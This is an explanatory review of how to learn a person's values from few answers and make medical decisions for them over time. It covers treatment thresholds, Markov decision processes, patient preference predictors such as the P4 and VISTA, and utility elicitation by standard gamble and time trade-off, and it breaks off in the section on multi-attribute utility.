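# Eliciting Preferences and Making Value-Sensitive Decisions over Time with Little Data

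## How a decision made for someone differs from a prediction

A value-sensitive decision is one whose best answer depends on both the facts and what a particular person wants. Examples include whether to take a blood thinner for years and whether to spend a last summer at home or in treatment. Two people can agree on every fact, face the same odds, and still be right to choose differently. Anyone who decides for another person, or helps them decide, therefore has to learn what that person values, usually from a few answers, and often has to decide again as the situation changes. Economists, statisticians, physicians and AI researchers have worked on this problem, and they disagree about what a person's values are and how an adviser can learn them. Many of the standard cases come from medicine, where treatment happens in stages, doctors have little data on any one patient, and patients with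 the same prognosis can want different things.

### Prediction and expected utility

Much of machine learning solves a simpler problem, called supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples to predict an output (a label, number or text) from an input (a description of a case). Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give the example of credit scoring, where the input x is an applicant's age, income and credit history, and the output y is the expected profit or loss from giving that applicant a card. The standard definition assumes that inputs come from one fixed probability distribution. The program searches for the function h with the smallest average loss on new cases from that distribution, where loss measures the gap between h(x) and y.

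A decision needs a second ingredient. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, separate "prediction", meaning how likely each outcome is under each option, from "preferences", meaning how much the person values each outcome. Expected utility theory combines the two. A utility function U gives every outcome o a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers, and the expected utility of an act A is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely A makes each outcome:

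EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows how much the recommendation depends on the utilities. The chance of rain is 60%. One walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so this walker should take it. Another walker assigns the same outcomes 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker should leave it. Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them, so asking only for a ranking would miss the difference.

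Expected utility is the prevailing account of rational choice, but it is disputed. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that are hard or impossible to compare, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Difficult comparisons are common in medical care, where a patient may have to weigh months of life against the ability to speak.

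### The treatment threshold

The simplest medical decision has two options, to treat or not, and one unknown, whether the patient is ill. Let p be the probability of illness. There are four outcomes, with utilities U1 (ill and treated), U2 (healthy and treated), U3 (ill and untreated) and U4 (healthy and untreated). Then

EU(treat) = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

EU(do not treat) = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

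Write B for U1 − U3, the benefit of treating an ill person, and H for U4 − U2, the harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment has the higher expected utility when p × B > (1 − p) × H, and rearranging gives the rule:

treat when p > H / (H + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace this result to Pauker and Kassirer, who published it in 1975. The result also makes it simpler to ask patients about their values. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out that the threshold alone leads to the same choices as the four utilities, so one number per patient is enough.

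Two patients, Ana and Ruth, each have a 20% chance of having the disease. Both count the harm of needless treatment as 1. Ana values the benefit of treatment if she is ill at 9, so her treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Ruth values it at 3, perhaps because the extra time means less to her, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Treatment is right for Ana, with an expected gain of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0, but wrong for Ruth, who would have an expected loss of 0.2.

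Now suppose a better model puts the chance of disease at 18%. Ana is still above her threshold and Ruth is still below hers, so neither choice changes. The estimate would have to fall below 10% to change Ana's choice, or rise above 25% to change Ruth's. But a doctor who mistook Ruth's values for Ana's would give Ruth the wrong treatment even with the better estimate. *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* (Sengupta and Panda, 2026) makes the general point that a model can improve on the usual accuracy scores and still leave most patients on the same side of the threshold, so their treatment doesn't change and their health need not improve.

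Real thresholds vary far more than Ana's and Ruth's. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculated thresholds for people who have had a blood clot and could keep taking the anticoagulant rivaroxaban to prevent another. In the trial they used, 7.1% of patients on placebo had a new clot against 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%, and the drug added a 4.8% risk of bleeding. All these patients already have the condition, so the threshold applies to the risk of a new clot. It equals 4.8% divided by 0.81, multiplied by how bad the patient thinks a bleed is compared with a clot. For someone who thinks them equally bad, the threshold is 5.9%. Most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad, which gives 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which gives 0.3%. A patient with a 3% risk of another clot should therefore stop the drug under the first two sets of values and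 take it under the third, even if the 3% is exact.

A doctor's own values are a poor substitute for the patient's. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports a discrete-choice experiment, in which 152 patients and 164 physicians chose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments. The two groups weighed strokes and bleeds differently. The patients weighed a disabling stroke 2.6 times as heavily as a major bleed outside the skull and 16 times as heavily as a lesser bleed that still needed attention.

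### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions depend mainly on prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, contrasts two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. A ruler deciding whether to hold a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

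Kleinberg and colleagues take their medical example from hip and knee replacement in the American Medicare programme. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it makes little sense for someone who will die soon. Among 98,090 patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. The researchers predicted those deaths from earlier insurance claims and simulated reassigning operations from the tenth of patients at highest predicted risk to other eligible patients. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect 158 million dollars a year.

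Kleinberg and colleagues say that their result depends on a payoff function the decision-maker already knows. They counted an operation as futile if the patient died within a year, a cutoff they based on studies of recovery times. That cutoff is reasonable for a policy covering thousands of people, but a patient in severe pain who would gladly go through surgery for four good months would set a shorter one. A mortality model does not include that patient's preference.

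*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of a prediction as the drop in expected loss when a decision-maker uses it, and shows that this value is never negative when the prediction gives the true probabilities. The value can be zero, as it was when Ana's 20% became 18%. The definition also assumes that the action does not influence the predicted quantity, which is true of rain but not of most treatment outcomes.

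### Decisions in sequence

Doctors can usually gather more information before making every decision. Suppose Ana and Ruth can first have a biopsy that is correct for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people with their 20% risk, 180 of the 200 who are ill test positive, as do 80 of the 800 who are healthy. A positive result therefore raises the chance of disease to 180/260, or 69%, and a negative one lowers it to 20/740, or about 3%. Statisticians call this updated probability a posterior. The unknown can be a disease, with symptoms as the data, as in the example that *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses, or a person's values, with her answers as the data.

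The standard model for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- States describe the situation at each step. Here they are "untested", "positive" and "negative", with disease probabilities of 20%, 69% and 3%.
- Actions are the options in each state: treat, leave alone or, for someone untested, take the biopsy.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. The biopsy leads to "positive" with probability 0.26 and to "negative" with probability 0.74.
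- Rewards score each step. Say that both women count the biopsy itself as −0.5. Treatment then brings B if the patient is ill and −H if she is healthy.

The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

We can find the best policy by working backwards. After a positive result, treating Ana is worth 0.69 × 9 − 0.31 × 1, or about 5.9. After a negative result, she does best untreated, which is worth 0. The biopsy is therefore worth 0.26 × 5.9 − 0.5, or about 1.04, slightly more than the 1.0 from treating her at once. The same calculation gives −0.04 for Ruth, so she does better with no biopsy and no treatment. The best policy differs between the two women even though they have the same risk and the same test available.

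Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives general formulas for two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing, and the other between testing and treating without testing. With the numbers above, the thresholds are about 7% and 22% for Ana, and about 21% and 33% for Ruth. A chronic illness involves many more decisions, and an action that scores well today can rule out a better one next year.

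### How actions change the data

In a sequence of decisions, the decision-maker's own actions determine which situations come up next. Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with a program that learns to steer a car by copying a good human driver. The driver never lets the wheels leave the road, so the training examples contain no such position. If a small error puts the car half off the road, the program has no example of how to recover. Even a program that is right 99.99% of the time in the positions the driver encountered can therefore crash.

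*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a program copying an expert can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps if it errs with probability ε in situations the expert meets. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that allows up to ten errors, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound. The paper's remedy is to let the program act, have the expert mark what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on all the data so far. The program's mistakes during this training do little harm in a driving game, but in a clinic they would affect real patients.

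Acting on a prediction can also distort the evidence about whether the prediction was useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients pointless radiotherapy. The centre uses its records to build a model of six-month survival, then reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the new rule withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. They die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between the groups. The model then separates short survivors from long ones better than before, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would consider the rule a success.

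In a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, they prove that such cases make up a substantial class. They also show that, in this setting, if a model's stated risks match observed frequencies both before and after the hospital adopts it, the model has changed nothing, so it did not help with the decision.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that typical data sets record people's characteristics and outcomes but omit the decision made in between. A model fitted to such data predicts what happens under the decisions people made in the past. To choose a treatment, one instead needs to know how outcomes for the same kind of patient differ with and without it.

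### When other people respond

A forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but the result of a recommendation depends on how people respond to it. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers could see which job programme an algorithm recommended for each client, and largely ignored it. They also cite a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, a rate at which staff may stop paying attention. A patient can also decline a treatment, or agree to it and then not take the pills, and a daughter or an insurer can object. Even the plan that scores best is worth little if nobody will carry it out, so the adviser has to consider what the people involved will accept.

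### A policy is a function too

Mathematically, making a decision for someone can still be described as mapping an input to an output. A policy maps the history so far to an action, and a designer can add Ruth's stated values to the input. A large language model (LLM) in a consultation is likewise a function from the conversation so far to the next reply. Barto and Dietterich add that one can turn any supervised problem into a sequential one by treating small losses as large rewards, and they grant that modern methods blur the boundary between the two.

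A decision problem cannot, in general, be converted into a supervised learning problem, because supervised learning needs examples labeled with the right output. After a treatment, the doctor sees how the patient fared, but not whether another treatment would have been better, or by whose standards. A decision-maker aims for a good result for this person, while a predictor aims to match past outputs. The decision-maker's own choices also help produce the data. Both differences can be present even when the solution to the problem is a function.

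### Two kinds of scarcity

Two kinds of data are scarce, and the first is people's answers about their values. A patient will tolerate only a few questions, perhaps a dozen, and Sengupta and Panda think a complete and stable set of utilities can rarely be obtained at the bedside. Borrowing answers from similar people helps only partly. Bundorf and Polyakova object that recommending what "consumers like you" chose assumes that those consumers chose well, and there is plenty of evidence that people often don't.

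Observed trajectories are also scarce. A trajectory is the full course of states, actions and outcomes that one patient goes through, and each patient has only one. If a patient takes a drug, we never observe how they would have done without it. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) notes that, as a further consequence, a decision-maker cannot find out whether they overlooked something important about the actions they did not take. The shortage gets worse as the number of decisions grows. With two drugs to choose from at each of ten visits, there are 1,024 possible sequences. A register of 5,000 patients would have about five for each sequence if doctors spread them evenly, but doctors don't, so some sequences will have no patients.

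More data about a treatment's effects does not make up for a lack of data about the patient's values, or vice versa. Researchers could estimate the effects of rivaroxaban precisely from a register of a million patients, but they would not learn from it how Ruth feels about bleeding. They could find that out by talking with her for an hour, though they would learn nothing about the drug.

Researchers have taken five broad approaches to deciding under these conditions. One uses the choices of similar people to predict what the person would choose, and recommends that. Decision analysts ask the person questions, build a utility function from the answers and compute the best option. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the person's existing behavior. In an assistance game, a machine is designed to pursue the person's goal but isn't told what it is, and it acts, asks or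 holds back depending on how uncertain it is. Advocates of shared decision-making expect many patients to arrive without settled values, so they have the clinician and patient work them out in conversation.

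## Predicting what a person would choose

The first of these approaches is to predict a person's values from what similar people have wanted and, in newer versions, from what the person has said, written or chosen. Bioethicists have developed this idea in most detail for patients who can no longer speak for themselves.

### Family members as predictors

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Doctors resuscitate her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, a document recording the treatments a person would want. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

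When patients can't make their own decisions, most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates often get this wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin.

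Discussing preferences beforehand did not help in those data either, though the evidence on this is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were 29% more accurate. Across the studies in that review, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule in place of the surrogate. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. The rule is based only on what most Americans say in surveys and uses no information about the patient. In the same scenarios, the rule matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time and surrogates matched them 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier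 than the ones the researchers had to leave out.

If a rule that ignores the patient can predict her choice as well as her family can, a rule that uses some facts about her might do better. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor based on this reasoning. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about hypothetical medical situations and record details such as each person's age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would then estimate how likely someone like S is to want tube feeding in her condition, and her family and doctors could take the estimate into account.

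### A model of one person

Critics replied that even an accurate estimate of this kind fails to respect S, because it is based on facts about other people, not on her own reasons. Earp and colleagues designed their personalised version, the P4, to meet this objection. They would fine-tune an LLM (train it further) on text by or about one person, such as her emails, records of her past treatment decisions, her answers to questionnaires, or accounts from people close to her. The P4 is also meant to predict how strongly she held her preferences and how much say she would want her family to have. It might predict that S would want the feeding to continue, even if most women of her age would not.

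The National University of Singapore is developing a version. Its *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page describes a "patient co-pilot" that uses a series of scenarios to learn how people weigh longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. The tool then suggests treatments in new scenarios and shows the values behind each suggestion. The university reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype.

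That figure comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people aged 40 or over trained an agent built on GPT-4o and considered whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. The figure therefore covers at most 75 decisions. It is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers built the prototype to learn how people would respond to such an agent.

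### Larger tests of accuracy

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want CPR. The researchers, who included two earlier critics of the P4, compared three models: one using demographic data, one using data a hospital would probably have on file, and one using richer personal information. All three predicted participants' choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did. The best model was 70.6% accurate, about the same as usual estimates for surrogates.

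LLMs have reached similar figures from a person's earlier choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from real patients' answers. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between cancer treatments, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of 20 further choices. After seeing only five, it predicted 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (also Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) used 605 synthetic patients deciding between kidneys for transplant. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. Synthetic patients are probably easier to predict than real ones, since their choices follow a statistical model.

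*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and found that showing LLMs 20 of a respondent's decisions did little to improve their predictions of the rest. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached up to 82.4% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information about the person, but the LLMs failed to use it.

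Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, put more weight on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. The researchers gave LLM agents two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had the agents answer a social survey as those people would. The agents' accuracy was about 85% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have gotten about 68% right.

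GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. But any such percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the most common answer would be right.

### What other people's answers add

Researchers can predict a person's choices from a handful of answers if they also have data from a large group, but the handful alone would not be enough to learn the person's values. People's answers to different questions tend to be correlated, and researchers can learn from the group which ones are. The group's answers provide a prior, a probability distribution over what a new person might value before that person has answered anything.

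Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people in Ruth's position put length of life first and 30% put comfort first. Asked whether they would accept a month in intensive care for a small chance of another year, 80% of the comfort-first group refuse, as do 20% of the others. Before Ruth answers, the chance that she puts comfort first is 30%. If she refuses, it becomes

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

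A second answer of the same kind raises it to 87%. Her doctor could then make a fair guess at her answers to many other questions.

The method is less accurate for people with unusual preferences. Ruth might refuse intensive care because her sister died there, but want every other treatment. The calculation would still put her in the comfort-first group, and would need several more answers from her to correct the mistake.

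### VISTA

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) built a full system on this principle in *VISTA*. Their main data come from the World Values Survey, in which 5,652 people in the United States and Britain each answered about 130 questions on topics including religion, politics, ethics and science. They turned each question into a choice between statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite. They trained the system on 3,956 people and tested it on 848 others.

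The system works in four steps:

1. A neural network reads the statements a person has chosen so far and outputs a posterior over their values. The values take the form of 32 numbers, each with a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty. During training, a penalty pulls these estimates towards a common prior, so a person who has answered little stays close to the average.
2. A second network uses the values to give every statement a score s. The chance that the person prefers statement a to statement b is 1 / (1 + e^(s(b) − s(a))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Because the network works from the wording of a statement, it can also score statements that it never saw in training.
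3. To choose the next question, the program draws 64 possible sets of values from the posterior and works out how each would answer. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain about the answers it has to predict. A question that all 64 would answer alike has no value.
4. After each answer the program updates the posterior and scores the remaining questions again. It stops when the best of them scores below a set fraction of what the best first question scored for that person. The researchers chose the fraction using a separate group of respondents.

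Given all of a person's available answers, the value model correctly predicted 78.9% of the answers held back from it. Using the population average in place of the person's own values gave 72.7%, so most of the accuracy came from what people in general think, and the person's own values added 6.2 points. The gain was larger on questions that divided the population, where using the person's own values raised accuracy from 58.7% to 71.1%.

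On average, the program stopped after 8.1 of 131 possible questions, with 93.5% of the improvement that a person's full set of answers would bring. The first question alone brought 43.5%. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2%. Asking each new person so few questions depends on having data from thousands of earlier respondents who completed the whole survey.

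It also depends on how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate. Xu and colleagues found that the main dimension in the survey was religious traditionalism, and a few answers are enough to place most people on it. On a second data set, about medicine, science and general beliefs about the world, the program used a quarter of the 33 available questions and achieved only 62.5% of the possible improvement. Nobody has yet run VISTA on treatment decisions, which could resemble either data set.

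Xu and colleagues also used the inferred values to steer an LLM, by adding a vector computed from them to the model's internal activity. This worked less well. An LLM steered this way predicted 64.9% of answers correctly, compared with 63.3% for one steered with average values and 62.3% for one given the person's answers in its prompt. The value model was more accurate than all three, even with no information about the person. The steered LLM was right only 40.7% of the time when the person disagreed with the majority, which is when a personal prediction matters most.

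### Whose values the data contain

VISTA learns from what people say about themselves, but a hospital building a predictor would probably start with its own records, which show what happened to patients. A BMJ blog post describes a team of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists who set out to build a predictor for resuscitation. They soon had to decide whether it should predict a patient's recorded code status (the instruction about whether to attempt resuscitation) or the one the patient would have wanted. If doctors on a ward tend to write these instructions without asking patients, a model trained on the records will predict the doctors' habits. Similarly, if a hospital earns more from operating than from waiting, its records may overstate how many patients want surgery.

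Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, show that value judgments enter even a simple equation. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, and use the estimate to set drug doses and decide who qualifies for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for whether the patient was Black. Researchers had added the adjustment to make the estimate more accurate, but hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy against fairness. This required a judgment about how much each should count, which doctors can't see from the result on a lab report.

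The values in an LLM's advice are easier to change and harder to trace. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 about growth hormone for a short 14-year-old boy with no clear hormone deficiency. They gave it the same medical facts each time but told it to answer first as the boy's doctor, then as the insurance company, and then as his parents. Whoever writes the instructions can thus choose whose interests the advice serves. Without such instructions, the advice still depends on the training data and on the people who rated the model's earlier answers. About 40 contractors rated answers for InstructGPT, one of GPT-4's predecessors.

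Supporters of prediction can avoid much of this problem by training models on preferences that people state themselves. Rid and Wendler planned this from the start, and the Swiss researchers used a survey. Earp and colleagues would include health records in a P4, but they also suggest interviews and choice experiments. They want people to decide in advance which of their data the P4 may use. A P4 built on a general-purpose LLM would still start from that model's defaults, and its builders would have to test how far the personal data override them.

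### New situations and thin evidence

A person's past may also contain little that bears on the decision. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents a dilemma for predictors fine-tuned on a patient's writing. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on tube feeding, her family and doctors should read the message itself, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the LLM relies on patterns from its general training data, so its answer is in her style but is really a guess about people in general. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds a patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources, for the family and doctors to weigh.

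This seems right for cases like the message to the friend. Earp and colleagues' own example of a useful P4 output is a quotation that a search would also find, from a 1990 email in which a man says he would not want to be kept alive if he were unable to communicate.

Much of the evidence about what a person would choose is relevant without being a direct statement of it. VISTA's accuracy on unseen questions shows that answers on one subject carry some information about another. But the link between the subjects comes from other people's answers, and Marchegiani holds that a prediction respects the patient only if it rests on values the patient expressed. Earp and colleagues think this kind of demand holds a program to a higher standard than a relative. If a daughter correctly reports that her father would refuse a ventilator, nobody accuses her of disrespect for being unable to explain his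 reasons. This reply is weaker when the daughter heard it from her father and the program inferred it from strangers' answers.

Preferences can also change over time, and Yu and colleagues warn that past utilities may no longer be relevant. A person who valued independence above everything at 50 may have come to accept using a wheelchair by 70. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could use more recent material than an old advance directive. That would help only if the patient had produced such material since their outlook changed.

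### Choices a person would stand by

Even a correct prediction of someone's choice may be a poor guide to what should happen. Someone with a severe fear of needles might refuse a drip that would save their life, although they very much want to live. Earp and colleagues agree that a P4 should not predict that refusal. They want it to find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which will usually be the one the patient would have chosen.

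This makes the accuracy figures harder to use, because all the tests above scored predictions against the answers people gave or the choices they made. A program that correctly predicted the needle refusal would be marked right in such a test but would fail Earp and colleagues' standard. The answers may also be badly informed. If a volunteer says yes to CPR because they overestimate how often it works, a perfectly accurate program will reproduce that answer.

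Earp and colleagues concede that no method for predicting an incapacitated patient's preferences can be fully validated, because the patient cannot confirm the answer and may die or recover with a different outlook. They propose comparing programs with surrogates, such as a husband or a parent, on hypothetical scenarios. Where possible, they would also question people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover. Such studies could show whether a program predicts better than a surrogate. To find out whether the answers reflect considered values, researchers would also have to inform the volunteers properly and give them time to change their minds.

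### With and without someone to ask

The case for prediction is strongest when a patient cannot speak, left no directive and has nobody who knows them well. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study could not name anyone they would trust with such decisions. Without a prediction, a doctor they have never met may have to judge what they would want, and several studies in Shalowitz and colleagues' review found physicians less accurate than families at predicting patients' choices.

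When a patient has family who can decide for them, using a predictor needs to be justified. Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Critics reply that a program used to overrule relatives or settle their disputes should be clearly better, and the 70.6% in the Swiss study is not. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates supported using a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. Some feared that hospitals would use one to deny expensive care.

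The case for prediction is weakest when the patient can speak. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) would let a program suggest possible priorities or questions, but never let its inferences replace what the patient says now. It cites a review of 67 studies on using AI to measure or predict patients' values, which found that few of the tools helped patients think about their own priorities. Predictions that are wrong for three patients in ten are hard to defend when the doctor could ask the patient instead. They can still help the doctor decide what to ask first. If most people in Ruth's position put length of life first, the doctor can start by asking whether she does too.

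## Asking questions and computing the best option

Decision analysts ask a patient how much she values possible outcomes, such as living five more years with a feeding tube, and then calculate which treatment is best for her. She can often say how much an outcome would matter to her but not how likely each treatment is to bring it about, while her doctors often know the likelihoods but not her values. The analyst therefore takes the utilities from her answers and the probabilities from medical evidence.

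### From preferences to numbers

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this procedure its foundation. They considered a person's preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and set out four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
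- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N at the same odds.

In 1947 they proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Her preferences determine the function except for its zero point and unit, which the analyst can set freely, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. She doesn't need to think in numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can take preferences as basic and derive the utilities from them.

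The proof also gives a way to measure utilities. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, for every outcome in between there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the outcome's utility is also p.

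People's choices often violate expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't settle whether people ought to follow the theory. But the violations are a practical problem for an analyst, who has to work from the answers people give.

### Gambles and years of life

The standard gamble puts von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction to people almost unchanged. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, which concerns people with a type of brain tumour, describes the usual form. The respondent chooses between living in a given state of health for certain and a gamble with chance p of perfect health and chance 1 − p of immediate death. At the value of p that makes the two equally attractive,

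U(state) = p

Interviewers look for this value in steps. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, which is about breast reconstruction, an interviewer might ask a patient to choose between a guaranteed good result and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she takes the gamble, the interviewer changes the chances to 90% and 10%, and keeps lowering the chance of an excellent result until she prefers the guaranteed one. A patient who is indifferent at 90% gives the good result a utility of 0.9, on a scale where poor is 0 and excellent is 1. Each patient did this for seven intermediate outcomes.

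To compare this number with utilities on a scale that starts at death, the analyst has to link the two scales. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* gives the general equation, in which q is the chance of the worse outcome at the point of indifference:

U(middle) = q × U(worse) + (1 − q) × U(better)

Suppose a second gamble shows that the patient values a poor reconstruction at 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and an excellent result is 1. The good result is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98.

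The time trade-off replaces risk with length of life. *Comparing EQ-5D-5L, PROPr, SF-6D and TTO utilities* asked people to imagine exactly ten more years in their current health, and to say how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. If t years in full health are as good as ten in the current state, then

U(state) = t / 10

Someone who would give up four years therefore has a utility of 0.6. The formula assumes that every year counts equally. A woman who mainly wants to see her daughter's wedding next summer might readily give up her later years, and her health would then get a low score for a reason unrelated to her health. In a standard gamble, a person who dreads any risk of death will accept only a very high p, which raises the score. This is one reason the two methods often give different scores for the same state. The illness can make one method easier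 to use. Because seizures are short and intermittent, the researchers in the seizure study thought respondents would find it easier to consider risks than to trade away days of life, so they chose gambles.

A utility for each year of life can serve as the reward in a Markov decision process. Five years at a utility of 0.6 add up to three quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health.

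Health systems use average utilities of this kind to decide what to pay for. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports time trade-off interviews with 1,200 members of the British public about 102 health states. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes health on five dimensions with five levels each, which gives 3,125 possible states, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) from ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

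New values can change how cost-effective a drug appears even if the drug works as well as before. Rowen and colleagues found that anxiety or depression and problems with usual activities have a greater relative effect on the new utilities than on the old ones. NICE's consultation document describes a reanalysis of 39 past decisions to see how the new values would have affected cost-effectiveness estimates. The ABPI warns that the change could affect patients' access to medicines.

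### Several attributes at once

Asking a separate question about every possible outcome soon becomes impractical. Analysts usually break outcomes into attributes, such as survival and physical function, and score each attribute from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The additive form, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, is a weighted sum of the scores:

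U(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + w_d u_d(x_d)

Here d is the number of attributes, u₁(x₁) is the outcome's score on the first attribute, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. When the scores are known, only the weights remain to be learned, and the utility function is linear in them.

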